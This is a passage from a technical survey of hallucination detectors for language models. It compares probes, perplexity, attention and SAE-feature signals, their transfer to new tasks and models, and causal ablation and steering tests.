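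| Detector | Question answering, Llama-3.1-8B | All 17 datasets, Llama-3.1-8B | All 17, Llama-3.2-3B | All 17, Qwen3-8B | All 17, Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.745 | 0.757 | 0.733 |
| Perplexity | 0.760 | 0.732 | 0.664 | 0.648 | 0.686 |
| EigenScore | 0.620 | 0.623 | 0.651 | 0.609 | 0.613 |
| ICR Probe | 0.607 | 0.611 | 0.587 | 0.587 | 0.593 |

The plain probe, SAPLMA, leads in every column, and both mechanistic detectors do worse than perplexity, which takes almost no computation. EigenScore uses no labelled answers, so its gap to SAPLMA partly reflects the value of labels. ICR Probe had the same labels as SAPLMA, so its result is clearer evidence against a mechanistic signal. ICR Probe may do better in its original form, because Li and colleagues adapted several detectors to fit their benchmark.

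The benchmark leaves out lookback ratios, attention sinks and SAE features, so it can't settle the question for mechanistic signals in general. Li and colleagues also report no human check of GPT-4o-mini's labels, and they don't divide RAGTruth by task. They used the test labels to decide whether a high or a low score meant hallucination, so a detector that would have scored 0.45 appears as 0.55. This inflates the scores of the weakest detectors. Some test sets are also very small. HumanEval, a set of programming problems, has only 33 test answers, and the 95% confidence interval for SAPLMA on it runs from 0.56 to 0.94.

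EigenScore's largest lead over SAPLMA was on MBPP, another set of programming problems. It scored 0.747 to SAPLMA's 0.612 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.778 to 0.686 on Llama-3.2-3B. On both models it beat every trained detector in the benchmark, even though it uses no labels. A plausible reason is that a model that can't solve a problem writes a different program each time.

EigenScore's advantage over SAPLMA may not come entirely from the hidden states. SelfCheckGPT, which compares only the text of the sampled answers, also scored 0.747 on Llama-3.1-8B, though its score on the 3B model was lower than EigenScore's (about 0.70). On the Qwen3 models, EigenScore was close to chance (0.526 and 0.531) and scored lower than SAPLMA (0.566 and 0.671).

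### Plain probes on long answers

Plain probes get their strongest results on long answers, which mix true and false details. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) asked models for detailed answers about subjects such as famous people and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web to check each entity, such as a name, date or citation. A linear probe near the end of the model scores every token, and each entity's score is the highest score among its tokens.

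An entity may contain only one wrong token, such as the last digits in "born in 2002", so the training loss changes as training proceeds:

$$\text{loss} = (1-\omega)\sum_i w_i\,\text{BCE}(y_i, p_i) + \omega\sum_s \text{BCE}\left(y_s, \max_{i \in s} p_i\right)$$

BCE is the usual penalty for a wrong probability, p is the probe's output for token i, y is the label of a token or of a whole entity s, and w gives tokens inside entities ten times the weight of other tokens. At first ω is 0, and the probe learns from every token. By the time ω has risen to 1, one high-scoring token is enough to identify a false entity.

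The table compares the probe's AUROC with the AUROC of the best of three uncertainty scores: perplexity, token entropy and semantic entropy. The probes' training data included no examples from MATH or from HealthBench, which contains medical conversations.

| Test set | Llama-3.1-8B: probe | Llama-3.1-8B: best uncertainty score | Llama-3.3-70B: probe | Llama-3.3-70B: best uncertainty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
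| LongFact (long answers) | 0.854 | 0.760 | 0.867 | 0.714 |
| HealthBench (long answers) | 0.856 | 0.665 | 0.873 | 0.647 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.918 | 0.938 | 0.948 | 0.842 |
| MATH (solutions) | 0.845 | 0.852 | 0.864 | 0.793 |

The HealthBench result matters most here. The probes did as well on medical answers as on familiar topics, which is evidence against the usual worry that plain probes learn the topics of their training set. Long training answers seem to have helped, since probes trained only on short ones scored about 0.10 lower on LongFact. The MATH result is harder to interpret because a solution's score is the maximum over all its tokens, which tends to rise with length, and wrong solutions may simply be longer.

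Obeso and colleagues reached higher AUROCs on LongFact, 0.894 and 0.905, when they also trained small additions to the model's weights. On text written by other models, these detectors stayed within about 0.02 to 0.04 of their usual AUROC. However, they are not plain probes, because the training changes the model's hidden states.

Errors in Claude's labels limit what these figures can show. In a test with errors planted in Wikipedia passages, Claude caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. At those rates, if 500 of 1,000 entities were false, Claude would label 403 of the false ones and 79 of the true ones as hallucinated. Even a detector that classified every entity correctly would have an AUROC of only 0.82 against these labels, if Claude's mistakes were random. The probes scored higher than that, so either Claude makes fewer mistakes on ordinary answers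 than on planted errors, or the probes have learned some of its mistakes. They could have learned them because entities that Claude could not verify also counted as hallucinated, so a probe could score higher by flagging obscure names.

Obeso and colleagues also did not compare the probes with a mechanistic detector. They have released their labelled answers, so other researchers could test detectors that use SAE features or attention scores on the same entities, alongside a rule that uses only an entity's type and its position in the answer.

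## Moving a detector to new tasks and new models

The probes that Obeso and colleagues trained did as well on medical conversations as on familiar topics, but the model and the task, writing a long answer, stayed the same. Users often need a detector to handle more than a change of topic. They may move to a new dataset for the same task, such as from summarizing news to summarizing meetings, or to a new kind of task, such as from summarizing to arithmetic. They may also replace the model and have no labelled answers from the new one.

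In theory, mechanistic signals should transfer to a new dataset or task better than raw hidden states, because they track the failure itself and not the topic or phrasing. They should also transfer better to a new model, because the individual numbers in a hidden state mean different things in different models, while an attention weight is a share of one head's attention in every transformer.

### New datasets and new tasks

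Plain probes have trouble with new tasks. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (*LLMs Know More Than They Show*, 2024) trained a probe on each of ten datasets, including trivia, mathematics, common-sense puzzles and film reviews, and tested it on the other nine. They counted any wrong answer as a hallucination. Their probes used the hidden state at the exact answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On Mistral-7B-Instruct's answers to TriviaQA, this gave an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.71 for probes at the last token of the response.

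Most probes scored above 0.5 on datasets they had not trained on, but the lowest logit among the answer's tokens, a score that needs no training, usually did about as well. The probes had a clear advantage only when the training and test tasks needed similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions or two common-sense tasks. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several skill-specific signals of truth instead of a universal one.

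Their scoring favored the probes. They counted an AUROC of 0.4 as 0.6, reasoning that a reversed signal is still informative, and they used the layer and token that worked best on the test dataset. A probe in real use would have neither advantage. However, they trained each probe on a single dataset, and training on several might have helped.

This leaves open whether a mechanistic signal would do better. *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* compares both kinds of detector on the two tasks from the Lookback Lens study, question answering and news summarization. Its detector, CHARM, treats attention weights above 0.05 as links between tokens and could learn to compute lookback ratios. The table gives token-level AUROCs.

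| Detector | Questions only | Summaries only | Questions to summaries | Summaries to questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens | 0.719 | 0.744 | 0.686 | 0.620 |
| Probe on layer 24 | 0.730 | 0.713 | 0.634 | 0.638 |
| CHARM | 0.748 | 0.754 | 0.641 | 0.655 |

Of the three detectors, Lookback Lens transferred best in one direction and worst in the other, much as Matys and colleagues had found. Their average scores over both directions are within 0.02 of one another. The probe also lost the large lead it had on familiar tasks in the original study. Because the training and test sets shared no text this time, that loss supports the suspicion that overlapping windows had helped the probe.

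The best signal also depends on the task. Adding hidden states to CHARM's attention features lowered its AUROC to 0.722 on questions about a source document and to 0.709 on summaries of one. On tasks without a source document, adding hidden states raised AUROC from 0.704 to 0.778 for identifying whom a pronoun refers to, and from 0.765 to 0.808 for arithmetic. Attention to a document may be enough to detect when a model fails to use it, but it is less useful for errors with other causes.

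*CrossHallu* (2026) tested six models on transfer between English and Arabic questions and between Arabic datasets. Hidden states were the most informative and most transferable group of features, though attention features improved detection for some models and some kinds of transfer. Dubanowska and colleagues got near-chance results when they moved both kinds of detector from RAGTruth to SQuAD. Together, these findings give little support to the idea that mechanistic signals generally transfer better to new tasks.

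### Why a new model breaks attention features

An attention weight has the same meaning in every model, but a detector such as Lookback Lens also depends on which head each weight comes from. Heads have no fixed order. Suppose a layer has two heads, and at some token the first adds the vector (2, 0) to the hidden state and the second adds (1, 3), for a total of (3, 3). Swapping the heads, along with all their matrices, doesn't change the total, so the model produces the same text.

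Now suppose a detector has learned one positive and one negative weight for the lookback ratios of these heads:

$$P(\text{hallucination}) = \sigma(5\,LR_2 - 5\,LR_1)$$

On a supported answer, the first head has a ratio of 0.9 and the second has 0.2. The detector computes σ(1.0 − 4.5) = σ(−3.5), or about 0.03, and correctly treats the answer as safe. After the swap, the ratios are 0.2 and 0.9, so the detector computes σ(3.5), or about 0.97, and flags the same answer even though the model is effectively the same.

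Nothing in training puts heads in a particular order, so two separately trained models will have similar heads in different places. Layers are less interchangeable because each one works on the output of the one before, but their numbers don't match up between models either. Layer 24 is close to the end of a model with 28 layers and only a little past the middle of one with 40.

*LEMON* found little correlation between the lookback ratios of heads in the same position in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. In one example, both models described a restaurant as open from Monday to Sunday, although it was closed on Mondays according to the data. The correlation at the word "Sunday" was 0.04. Over 104 words that both models had hallucinated, it averaged 0.07 and never exceeded 0.19. The sentences around these words differed, which may account for some of the mismatch.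 Comparing one model with itself at two different words would show how much the ratios vary with the text alone.

### A detector that ignores head order

LEMON, the detector, treats tokens as a network linked by attention, as CHARM does, but it handles the heads differently. In its more accurate version, one small network processes each head's attention separately, using the same learned weights for every head in every layer. This produces a vector φ for head h of layer l. LEMON averages these vectors over all L layers and H heads, and a second network g turns the average into a score:

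$$\text{score} = g\left(\frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l,h}\varphi^{l,h}\right)$$

In the two-head example, LEMON would average the vectors for 0.9 and 0.2, which gives the same result in either order. Averaging also works for any number of heads and layers. However, LEMON can't learn to give a particular head more weight because of its position, since it uses only the attention patterns.

A second version lets heads and layers exchange information without relying on head order or absolute layer numbers. Both versions also use the probability the model gave each token, since this too has the same meaning in every model.

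The researchers tested LEMON on the three RAGTruth tasks with six models, each time training on five and testing on the sixth. The table gives AUROCs for the more accurate version, averaged over the tasks. The researchers scored each task separately, so differences between tasks can't inflate the results. "Aligned lookback" is Lookback Lens after pairing heads with similar average ratios.

| New model | Token probability | Aligned lookback | Hidden-state probe | LEMON | LEMON, attention only | Network on probabilities only |
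|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.578 | 0.613 | 0.529 | 0.749 | 0.702 | 0.647 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.523 | 0.542 | 0.525 | 0.755 | 0.672 | 0.671 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.676 | 0.575 | 0.510 | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.671 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.583 | 0.606 | 0.503 | 0.648 | 0.634 | 0.619 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.616 | 0.501 | 0.493 | 0.662 | 0.656 | 0.630 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.611 | 0.587 | 0.522 | 0.663 | 0.605 | 0.630 |
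| Average | 0.598 | 0.571 | 0.514 | 0.694 | 0.656 | 0.645 |

LEMON did best on every model. Lookback Lens without alignment averaged 0.515, close to guessing, and CHARM averaged 0.481. Making LEMON depend on the order of heads and layers lowered its average to 0.587, slightly below that of token probability alone. This drop is good evidence that head order was the main obstacle.

The last two columns show how much of the gain comes from attention. LEMON's average is 0.096 higher than that of token probability, or 0.058 higher when token probabilities are removed from its input. A network trained only on token probabilities, without attention, beats the same baseline by 0.047. About half of LEMON's gain could therefore come from learning how to use the probabilities, and attention adds the other half. The probability network also receives each token's position in the answer, and a baseline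 that used only position would show whether the network had learned anything beyond position.

LEMON's lead over token probability averages 0.137 for the two Llama models and Mistral-7B, whose answers were labelled by humans, but only 0.054 for the other three models, whose answers were labelled by Qwen2.5-32B. The researchers checked a sample of Qwen's labels and found that it often flagged supported statements as hallucinations, which lowers the score of any good detector.

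The training models also included a close relative of each test model, such as Llama-2-13B when the test was on Llama-2-7B. This mattered little. When LEMON was trained on one model and tested on the other five, most of them unrelated to it, it still averaged 0.669, compared with 0.598 for token probability.

In a harder test, the researchers applied the trained detectors to ten other models and two new datasets of questions without source documents. LEMON's AUROC averaged 0.677, ranging from 0.551 to 0.794, while token probability averaged 0.538. Each model had at most 100 test answers. On one model, token probability scored 0.363, which means it usually ranked correct and hallucinated answers in the wrong order. Leaving that model out reduces LEMON's lead from 0.139 to 0.109. LEMON was trained only on contextual hallucinations, so its success on factual questions suggests that it detects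 more than whether a model ignores its source.

LEMON's advantage nearly disappears once labelled answers from the new model are available. A simple classifier using LEMON's features beat Lookback Lens by 0.022 when both were trained on the same ten labelled answers, and the two were about equal with more. Ignoring head order is therefore useful mainly when there are no labels to show which heads matter.

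### Fairer tests for hidden states

The hidden-state probe in the LEMON comparison had little chance of succeeding. It used layer 24 of every model. To make the hidden states the same size, the researchers padded the shorter ones with zeros, then compressed them all to 128 numbers. They did not try to match what each number represented across models, although they did try to match heads for Lookback Lens. The AUROC of 0.514 therefore shows that hidden states from different models are not directly comparable, but they may still contain a transferable signal.

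The choice of layer may also have hurt performance. In *Beyond Token Probes*, Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2025) trained a separate probe for each combination of layer and token they examined in three models. On questions about films, the best place to probe Mistral-7B was layer 14 at the first token of the answer. Probing the other two models at that position lowered AUROC by about 0.07 compared with their own best positions.

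The ACT-ViT detector takes in hidden states from all layers and tokens, much as an image classifier takes in a grid of pixels. Each model has its own adapter, a matrix that converts its hidden states to a shared format, and a single network processes the converted states from every model. Only the adapter needs training for a new model, and the resulting detector still beat ordinary probes. But training the adapter requires labelled answers from the new model, so this is an easier test than LEMON's.

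Two methods from November 2026 avoid the need for new labels. *HalluWord* (2026) describes OmniProbe, which moves a probe between vision-language models. To fit it, researchers run the old model over answers that the new model wrote, which gives pairs of hidden states for the same words. They then use ridge regression, a form of linear regression that discourages large weights, to learn a matrix W that converts the new model's hidden states h into the old model's:

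$$\hat{h}_{\text{old}} = W(h_{\text{new}} - \mu_{\text{new}}) + \mu_{\text{old}}$$

Here each μ is a model's average hidden state. The old probe can then score the converted states without any retraining.

*Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) matches language models using ordinary unlabelled text and moves probes for truthfulness, safety and prompt injection between them. The probes that transferred best were the simplest. They use only the difference between the average hidden states of the two classes:

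$$\text{score} = (\mu_{\text{false}} - \mu_{\text{true}})\cdot h$$

These matched or beat logistic regression tuned on the original model. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that the hallucination signal is mostly a shift along one direction. However, a closer match between two models' hidden states did not guarantee better transfer.

Hidden states can also transfer if a detector compares them only with one another. In *CHORD*, Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) first trained a small network on one model's raw hidden states and tested it on another's, which gave AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.52. They then averaged the hidden states of an answer's tokens, using weights based on the distances between them. With these features, the same kind of network scored 0.62 to 0.67 on all five pairs of models. Distances are a sensible choice because rotating the whole space changes the numbers in every hidden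 state but not the distances between them. However, the features only matched perplexity (about 0.63) and did worse than semantic entropy (about 0.75), neither of which needs training.

Deng and colleagues also ran a stricter test than LEMON's, in which none of the training models was related to the test model. EigenScore, which also compares hidden states only with one another, averaged 0.676 on Llama-3.2-3B and 0.688 on Llama-3.1-8B over seven datasets. Perplexity averaged 0.641 and 0.648, and semantic entropy, which uses no hidden states, did slightly better than EigenScore, at 0.697 and 0.706. Deng and colleagues report that their full detector, which learns relations between layers, tokens and parts of the hidden state, transferred better than the methods they compared it with. None of these studies tested LEMON and a matched hidden-state probe on the same answers, so it is unclear which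 transfers better to a new model.

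## Testing whether a detecting feature causes the error

The main reason to expect a mechanistic detector to transfer is that its signal helps produce the error. A high AUROC can't confirm this, because it only shows that the signal and the errors occur together. To test it, researchers have to change the signal inside the model and see whether the answers change.

### Causes, effects and companions

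A feature that predicts an error may be one of its causes. It may also be an effect, such as a feature that becomes active because the model has just written an implausible date. Or the feature and the error may both result from something else.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions about familiar names and 100 about unfamiliar ones, and gets 20 of the familiar and 80 of the unfamiliar ones wrong. One feature is active on every unfamiliar name and on no familiar one. It is therefore active for 80% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones, for an AUROC of 0.80. If the feature only responds to unusual spelling and no later layer uses it, removing it will leave all 100 errors in place. A feature that makes the model guess could have the same AUROC.

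### What an intervention can show

Most experiments on SAE features use some version of an edit that Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, write as

$$h' = h + (\tau - z)\,d$$

where h is the hidden state, d is the feature's direction, z is its current activation and τ is the activation the researchers want. Setting τ to zero ablates the feature, and setting it to the feature's average is a milder form of ablation. A τ above z steers the model towards the feature. If a feature has an activation of 6 and an average of 1, the two ablations subtract 6d and 5d, and steering to 10 adds 4d.

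If ablating a feature changes the model's answers, either the model was using that feature on those inputs or the ablation disrupted the model more generally. If nothing the researchers measured changes, the model didn't need the feature for those outcomes, though other features may have compensated for its loss. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, a 2026 study of image generators, explicitly treats a null result as evidence only about the outcomes it tested.

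Steering shows that a direction can change behaviour at a given strength, but not that the model ordinarily uses that direction, particularly if the push is much larger than any natural variation.

Patching copies a hidden state or a head's output from one run of the model into another, as Yu and colleagues did to trace wrong answers. Suppose the right answer leads the wrong one by 3 points when a question names a known singer and trails it by 1 when the singer is unknown. If copying one hidden state from the first run into the second puts the right answer ahead by 2, it has restored (2 + 1) / (3 + 1), or 75%, of the difference. The copied values come from a real run, so they are less artificial than zeros. Patching shows where the relevant information is, but a hidden state contains many features, so patching all of it doesn't show which one matters.

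In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Juli Huang (2026) ranks the possible conclusions from weakest to strongest: correlation, decodability, an intervention effect, a specific causal contribution and a mechanistic role. A detector with a good AUROC establishes only decodability.

### Features for known and unknown entities

The best-known causal experiments on hallucination features concern whether a model recognizes the person or thing in a question. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they dropped the cases in between. They then gave each SAE feature a separation score:

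$$s = f_{\text{unknown}} - f_{\text{known}}$$

Here f is the share of entities for which the feature is active at the last token of the name. A feature active on 90% of unknown entities and 10% of known ones scores 0.8. The researchers chose the feature whose lowest score across the four entity types was highest, so it had to work for songs as well as players. They found a feature for known entities the same way, with the subtraction reversed.

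The SAEs were trained on the base model, but the researchers tested the features in the chat model, which has learned to decline some questions. In Gemma 2 2B, steering with the unknown-entity feature made the model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. It also made the model refuse to say where the basketball star LeBron James was born. Steering with the known-entity feature slightly reduced refusals. In one example, the model invented a baseball career and a date of birth for a made-up player called Wilson Brown.

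These pushes were about twice as long as the hidden states themselves, so on their own they say little about normal operation. A second experiment is more convincing. The researchers altered every matrix W that writes to the hidden state so that it could no longer write along the unknown-entity direction d (a vector of length one):

$$W_{\text{new}} = W - d\,d^\top W$$

Refusals became much rarer, so the chat model seems to rely on this direction when it refuses. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

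The features also affect how the model retrieves facts. Two attribute-fetching heads, in layers 18 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B, attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Steering with the unknown-entity feature reduced this attention even when the name was known, and steering with the known-entity feature increased it. This may partly explain why SAT Probe works, since the low attention it measures could be partly an effect of an earlier feature that marks the name as unfamiliar.

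In their main steering experiment, Ferrando and colleagues measured refusals, not how many answers were true. Their results show that the features influence whether the model attempts an answer, but not that they make an attempted answer false. A separate feature in an older Gemma chat model, which is active on text about undisclosed or unknown information, predicted false answers with an AUROC of 0.732. That evidence is only predictive and doesn't show that the feature causes the false answers.

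In *Where Confabulation Lives*, Ardoin, Cai and Wunder also found directions linked to invented facts about unknown entities. They report that steering along these directions changes the model's behaviour with little disruption.

### A default refusal

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to decline questions by default. A group of "can't answer" features activates whenever a user asks something, and features for familiar names and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features. The model therefore answers that Michael Jordan plays basketball but declines to name a sport for Michael Batkin, whose name is unfamiliar.

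Interventions support most of this account. When researchers strengthened the known-answer features on the Batkin question, the model named an apparently random sport. Weakening them on the Jordan question sometimes produced words suggesting uncertainty. But strengthening the unknown-name features did not make the model decline the Jordan question, and most edits had to be large compared with the features' normal activations. The circuit is probably only part of the explanation.

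The model can also go wrong without any intervention. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous one that he did not write. Some known-answer features were weakly active, and strongly suppressing them made the model decline to answer. A detector that looked for unfamiliar names would probably miss this error, just as it would miss the claim that Barack Obama was born in Chicago.

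In a preliminary experiment from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), the same model made the opposite mistake. While playing a preschool student, it said that it didn't know the square root of 27, which it can normally give. Playing a child had boosted the "I don't know" features. These features influence refusals, but they don't reliably indicate missing knowledge.

### When an ablation seems to work

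In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino repeated the search for entity features in Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger model that reasons before it answers. The table gives AUROCs for separating known from unknown entities.

| Detector | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Best single SAE feature | 0.814 | 0.731 to 0.898 |
| Logistic regression on hidden states | 0.887 | 0.823 to 0.941 |
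| Difference between average hidden states | 0.859 | not given |

Vicentino describes the feature and the probes as statistically indistinguishable, but the intervals are wide enough that the plain probe could be clearly better. The feature's advantage is that a person can interpret it.

Steering with that feature did not improve the model's decisions about when to refuse. Vicentino then ablated 200 features at once, about 0.3% of the SAE's features. The effect was four to eight standard deviations larger than that of ablating random sets of 200, which would usually count as strong evidence of a causal role. But Claude judged the model's answers about known entities to be worse after the ablation.

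| Answers about known entities | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8% | 0% |
| Incorrect | 62% | 77% |
| Neither | 30% | 23% |

If the "neither" answers are mostly refusals, the model replaced both refusals and correct answers with false ones. A study that counted only refusals would then have reported an improvement, because the model declined fewer questions about entities it knew.

Vicentino concludes that the features form a circuit that induces hallucination. General damage to the model's recall could produce the same figures, because random sets of features control for the number of features removed but not for their importance to the model. A score on an unrelated task would help separate these explanations. The unmodified model also answered oddly few questions about known entities correctly (only 8%), which raises doubts about the questions or the judge.

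### Features that predict wrong choices

Multiple-choice questions make it easier to see whether an edit corrects an error. Nourbakhsh and colleagues used eight such datasets with two small Gemma 3 models. Classifiers using SAE features from the prompt's last token predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.715. The researchers then discarded features that depended heavily on the prompt's format, the letter or order of the options, or the text's topic and length. Of the rest, they kept 55 that seemed likely to influence the model's choice and edited them one at a time.

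They also adapted HalluSAE, which had called its features causal without editing them. The table shows how many answers changed. Each pair of feature and question appears five times, with a different edit each time.

| Features and place of edit | Edits | Wrong to correct | Correct to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected features, question or options | 41,280 | 35 | 36 |
| Random features, question or options | 28,545 | 8 | 13 |
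| HalluSAE features, last token | 3,650 | 5 | 9 |
| Random features, last token | 9,950 | 18 | 22 |

The selected features corrected 0.189% of the wrong answers they were tested on, compared with 0.058% for random features. That difference is statistically significant, so these features have some influence. But they also made 36 correct answers wrong while correcting 35 wrong ones. The direction of the effect could also reverse when the researchers reordered the options or changed the prompt format.

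HalluSAE's features changed the gap between the right answer and the strongest wrong one about seven times as much as random features did, but did not correct significantly more errors. As a detector, the adapted HalluSAE had an AUROC of 0.775, compared with 0.761 for a classifier on randomly chosen features.

Of HalluSAE's features, 95.5% failed the test for dependence on format or topic. The test is strict, since a feature fails if it ranks in the top fifth on any of four measures. If the measures were independent, 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, of all features would fail. HalluSAE's share is still far higher, which suggests that its classifier relies heavily on the form of the question. (The adaptation used two fixed layers per model instead of HalluSAE's own method of choosing layers.)

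### Features that change when a model learns new facts

Fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't know can make it worse at recalling facts it does know. *MoRFI* (Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas, 2026) trained three models on sets of questions in which the share of unknown facts rose in steps from 0% to 100%. It looked for SAE features whose average activation rose or fell steadily with that share, then steered the most damaged version of each model with one feature at a time.

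| Model | Trained on unknown facts | Same model, best single feature | Trained on known facts | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% | 39% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.1% | 22.7% | 36.0% | 21% |
| Mistral 7B | 15.7% | 21.9% | 31.9% | 38% |

The figures are the percentage of questions answered correctly, so the gains cannot come from refusals. Steering with features that had not changed during fine-tuning mostly lowered accuracy. The average relative gain was nearly as large on fresh questions (21.2%) as on the questions used for selection (23.0%), so choosing the best of hundreds of candidates seems to have exaggerated it only slightly. The model trained on known facts could also recall between 72% and 87% of the recovered facts, so some of the lost knowledge was evidently still in the steered model.

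In Llama and Mistral, the largest gain came from further lowering a feature that had already fallen. This is hard to explain if fine-tuning did its damage by lowering the feature, because raising it should then repair the damage. Dimakopoulos and colleagues say that their features influence recall but may not be the mechanism of forgetting. They also found that the features that had changed most between the two extreme versions were often poor for steering, so a feature can be a clear sign of damage but have little effect on it.

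### Retrieval heads and attention sinks

The clearest ablation results involve attention heads that copy from the supplied text. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) hid a sentence in a long, unrelated document and asked the model about it. A head's retrieval score is the fraction of the hidden sentence's tokens that it attended to most strongly just as the model wrote them. Only 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1.

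Masking the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, brought every model's score on this test below 50 out of 100, while masking random heads had much less effect. With the high-scoring heads masked, the models often wrote fluent but false answers. When Mistral-7B-Instruct answered questions about recent news articles, masking retrieval heads lowered F1 by up to 23.1%. Masking them made little difference when the model answered directly from memory, so the damage was fairly specific to copying.

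*Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) reports that masking 87 retrieval heads in OLMo-2 reduced recall from 100% to zero, while masking 87 other heads did not change recall. In Qwen2.5, masking 58 retrieval heads reduced recall to 58%. Masking that only changes where a head attends can understate the head's role, because the head still writes to the hidden state. *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026) removes the head's output instead.

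These experiments show that copying depends on retrieval heads and that disabling them can cause contextual hallucinations, but not how often ordinary hallucinations have this cause. Sun and colleagues found that LLaMA-2-7B-Chat had attended to the relevant text in most of its errors. Wu and colleagues also saw unmodified models fail while their retrieval heads were active but focused on the wrong passage.

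In other failures, the retrieval heads attended mainly to the first token of the input, a common attention sink. This suggests that a strong sink can be a symptom of the error, because a head must distribute its attention even when it finds nothing to retrieve. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) describes a head in LLaMA-2-7B that is active on code and dormant on Wikipedia text. The model's predictions on code depended strongly on that head's output.

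Ablations fit this view, at least for first-token sinks. In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) removed heads one at a time and found that removing those with the strongest first-token sinks hardly affected accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Removing 12.5% of Gemma-3-4B's heads, chosen by sink strength, lowered its average score on eight benchmarks only from 0.648 to 0.641. They also note that removing the first token itself can do serious harm. The sink is therefore useful to the model, even though many heads that rely on it can be removed with little loss.

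SinkProbe depends more on weaker sinks, which often lie in the answer. *Unveiling and Harnessing Hidden Attention Sinks* (2024) reports that reducing attention to sinks beyond the first token raised MMLU accuracy in more than three quarters of cases, though it lowered accuracy for some heads. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) recommends reducing hallucination by moving attention away from sinks in some settings and preserving sinks in others. None of this establishes that the sinks SinkProbe measures cause false answers.

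### A checklist for causal claims

The failures in these studies suggest six checks.

1. Confirm that the edit removes the intended component. Juli Huang found code that zeroed part of an attention layer's output after the layer had already mixed its heads together. In GPT-2, its results were almost unrelated to those of a correct ablation (correlation 0.06), and the two methods' lists of the five most important heads had none in common.
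2. Choose components on one set of questions and test them on another, using a measure that has room to move. GPT-2 got every arithmetic question wrong, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. The probability it gave to the right answer could still fall.
3. Compare with random components that match in number, layer, how often they are active and the size of the edit. HalluSAE's features were active on 58% of inputs and the random ones on about 0.13%, so that comparison was uneven.
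4. Count correct answers, false answers and refusals separately. When the model has a source document, faithfulness to it needs its own count. Can Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, points out that if a passage contains a wrong date, making the model rely on it more can increase both faithfulness and factual error.
5. Push in both directions. *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (2026) reports that ablating one group of heads in vision-language models reduced hallucination, ablating an opposing group increased it, and ablating random heads did little.
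6. Check for general damage. *AudioSAE* (2026) describes steering that cut a speech model's false detections of speech by 70%, while its word error rate on real speech rose only from 5.1% to 5.5%. Stronger steering badly impaired its comprehension.

Passing some of these checks doesn't guarantee passing the rest. Juli Huang selected five heads in GPT-2 that seemed important for copying words. On held-out data, ablating them lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.41 on average, compared with 0.03 for random heads and 0.05 for other heads in the same layers. Their effect on copying was larger than their effect on arithmetic, but the difference was not statistically significant and shrank in a larger test, so the heads may not be specific to copying.

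### Does a detector need a causal feature?

A detector only has to predict errors, so a feature that results from the error can work as well as one that causes it, and may work better. For example, a model might err because it lacks a fact, misreads a name or plays a role. A detector that uses a feature for one of these causes would miss errors from the other two, while one that uses a feature that becomes active after any of them could catch all three.

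*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports an extreme case in small transformers. Some of the models had attention heads whose patterns matched a hierarchical rule, but ablating certain of these heads made the models follow the rule more closely. A head's attention pattern can therefore indicate a behaviour that the head itself reduces.

A feature that helps cause an error should predict it more reliably when conditions change than one that is only correlated with it. A correlated feature predicts the error only as long as whatever connects them stays the same. For instance, attention to the image nearly stopped predicting false objects in LLaVA-1.5-13B's captions once the model described small objects first. A causal feature also gives developers something to repair, which a correlated feature doesn't.

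This argument holds only for errors produced by the same mechanism. If all the names in a new dataset were familiar, the feature for unfamiliar names in the 200-question example would give every answer the same score, and its AUROC would drop to 0.5 whether or not it caused the original errors. The entity features have some of the best causal evidence in this area, but they would probably still miss the Karpathy error.

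Nobody appears to have tested directly whether causal features transfer better. Researchers could take features with equal AUROCs on one task, split them by whether they pass the six checks, and train a detector on each group. Comparing both detectors with a plain probe on a new task would show whether causal evidence predicts transfer, or whether testing detectors on more kinds of data would be a better use of effort.

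## Running a detector while the model writes

A detector that runs during generation must score text as fast as the model writes it, and its operators must decide what to do when the score is high. The right choice depends on how much computation the signal takes and how often the model hallucinates.

### What each signal costs

Li and colleagues timed detectors on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with up to 100 examples from each of four datasets. The table shows the average time per dataset, apparently excluding the time the model took to write the original answer.

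| Detector | Extra responses per question | Seconds per 100 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0 | 4.5 |
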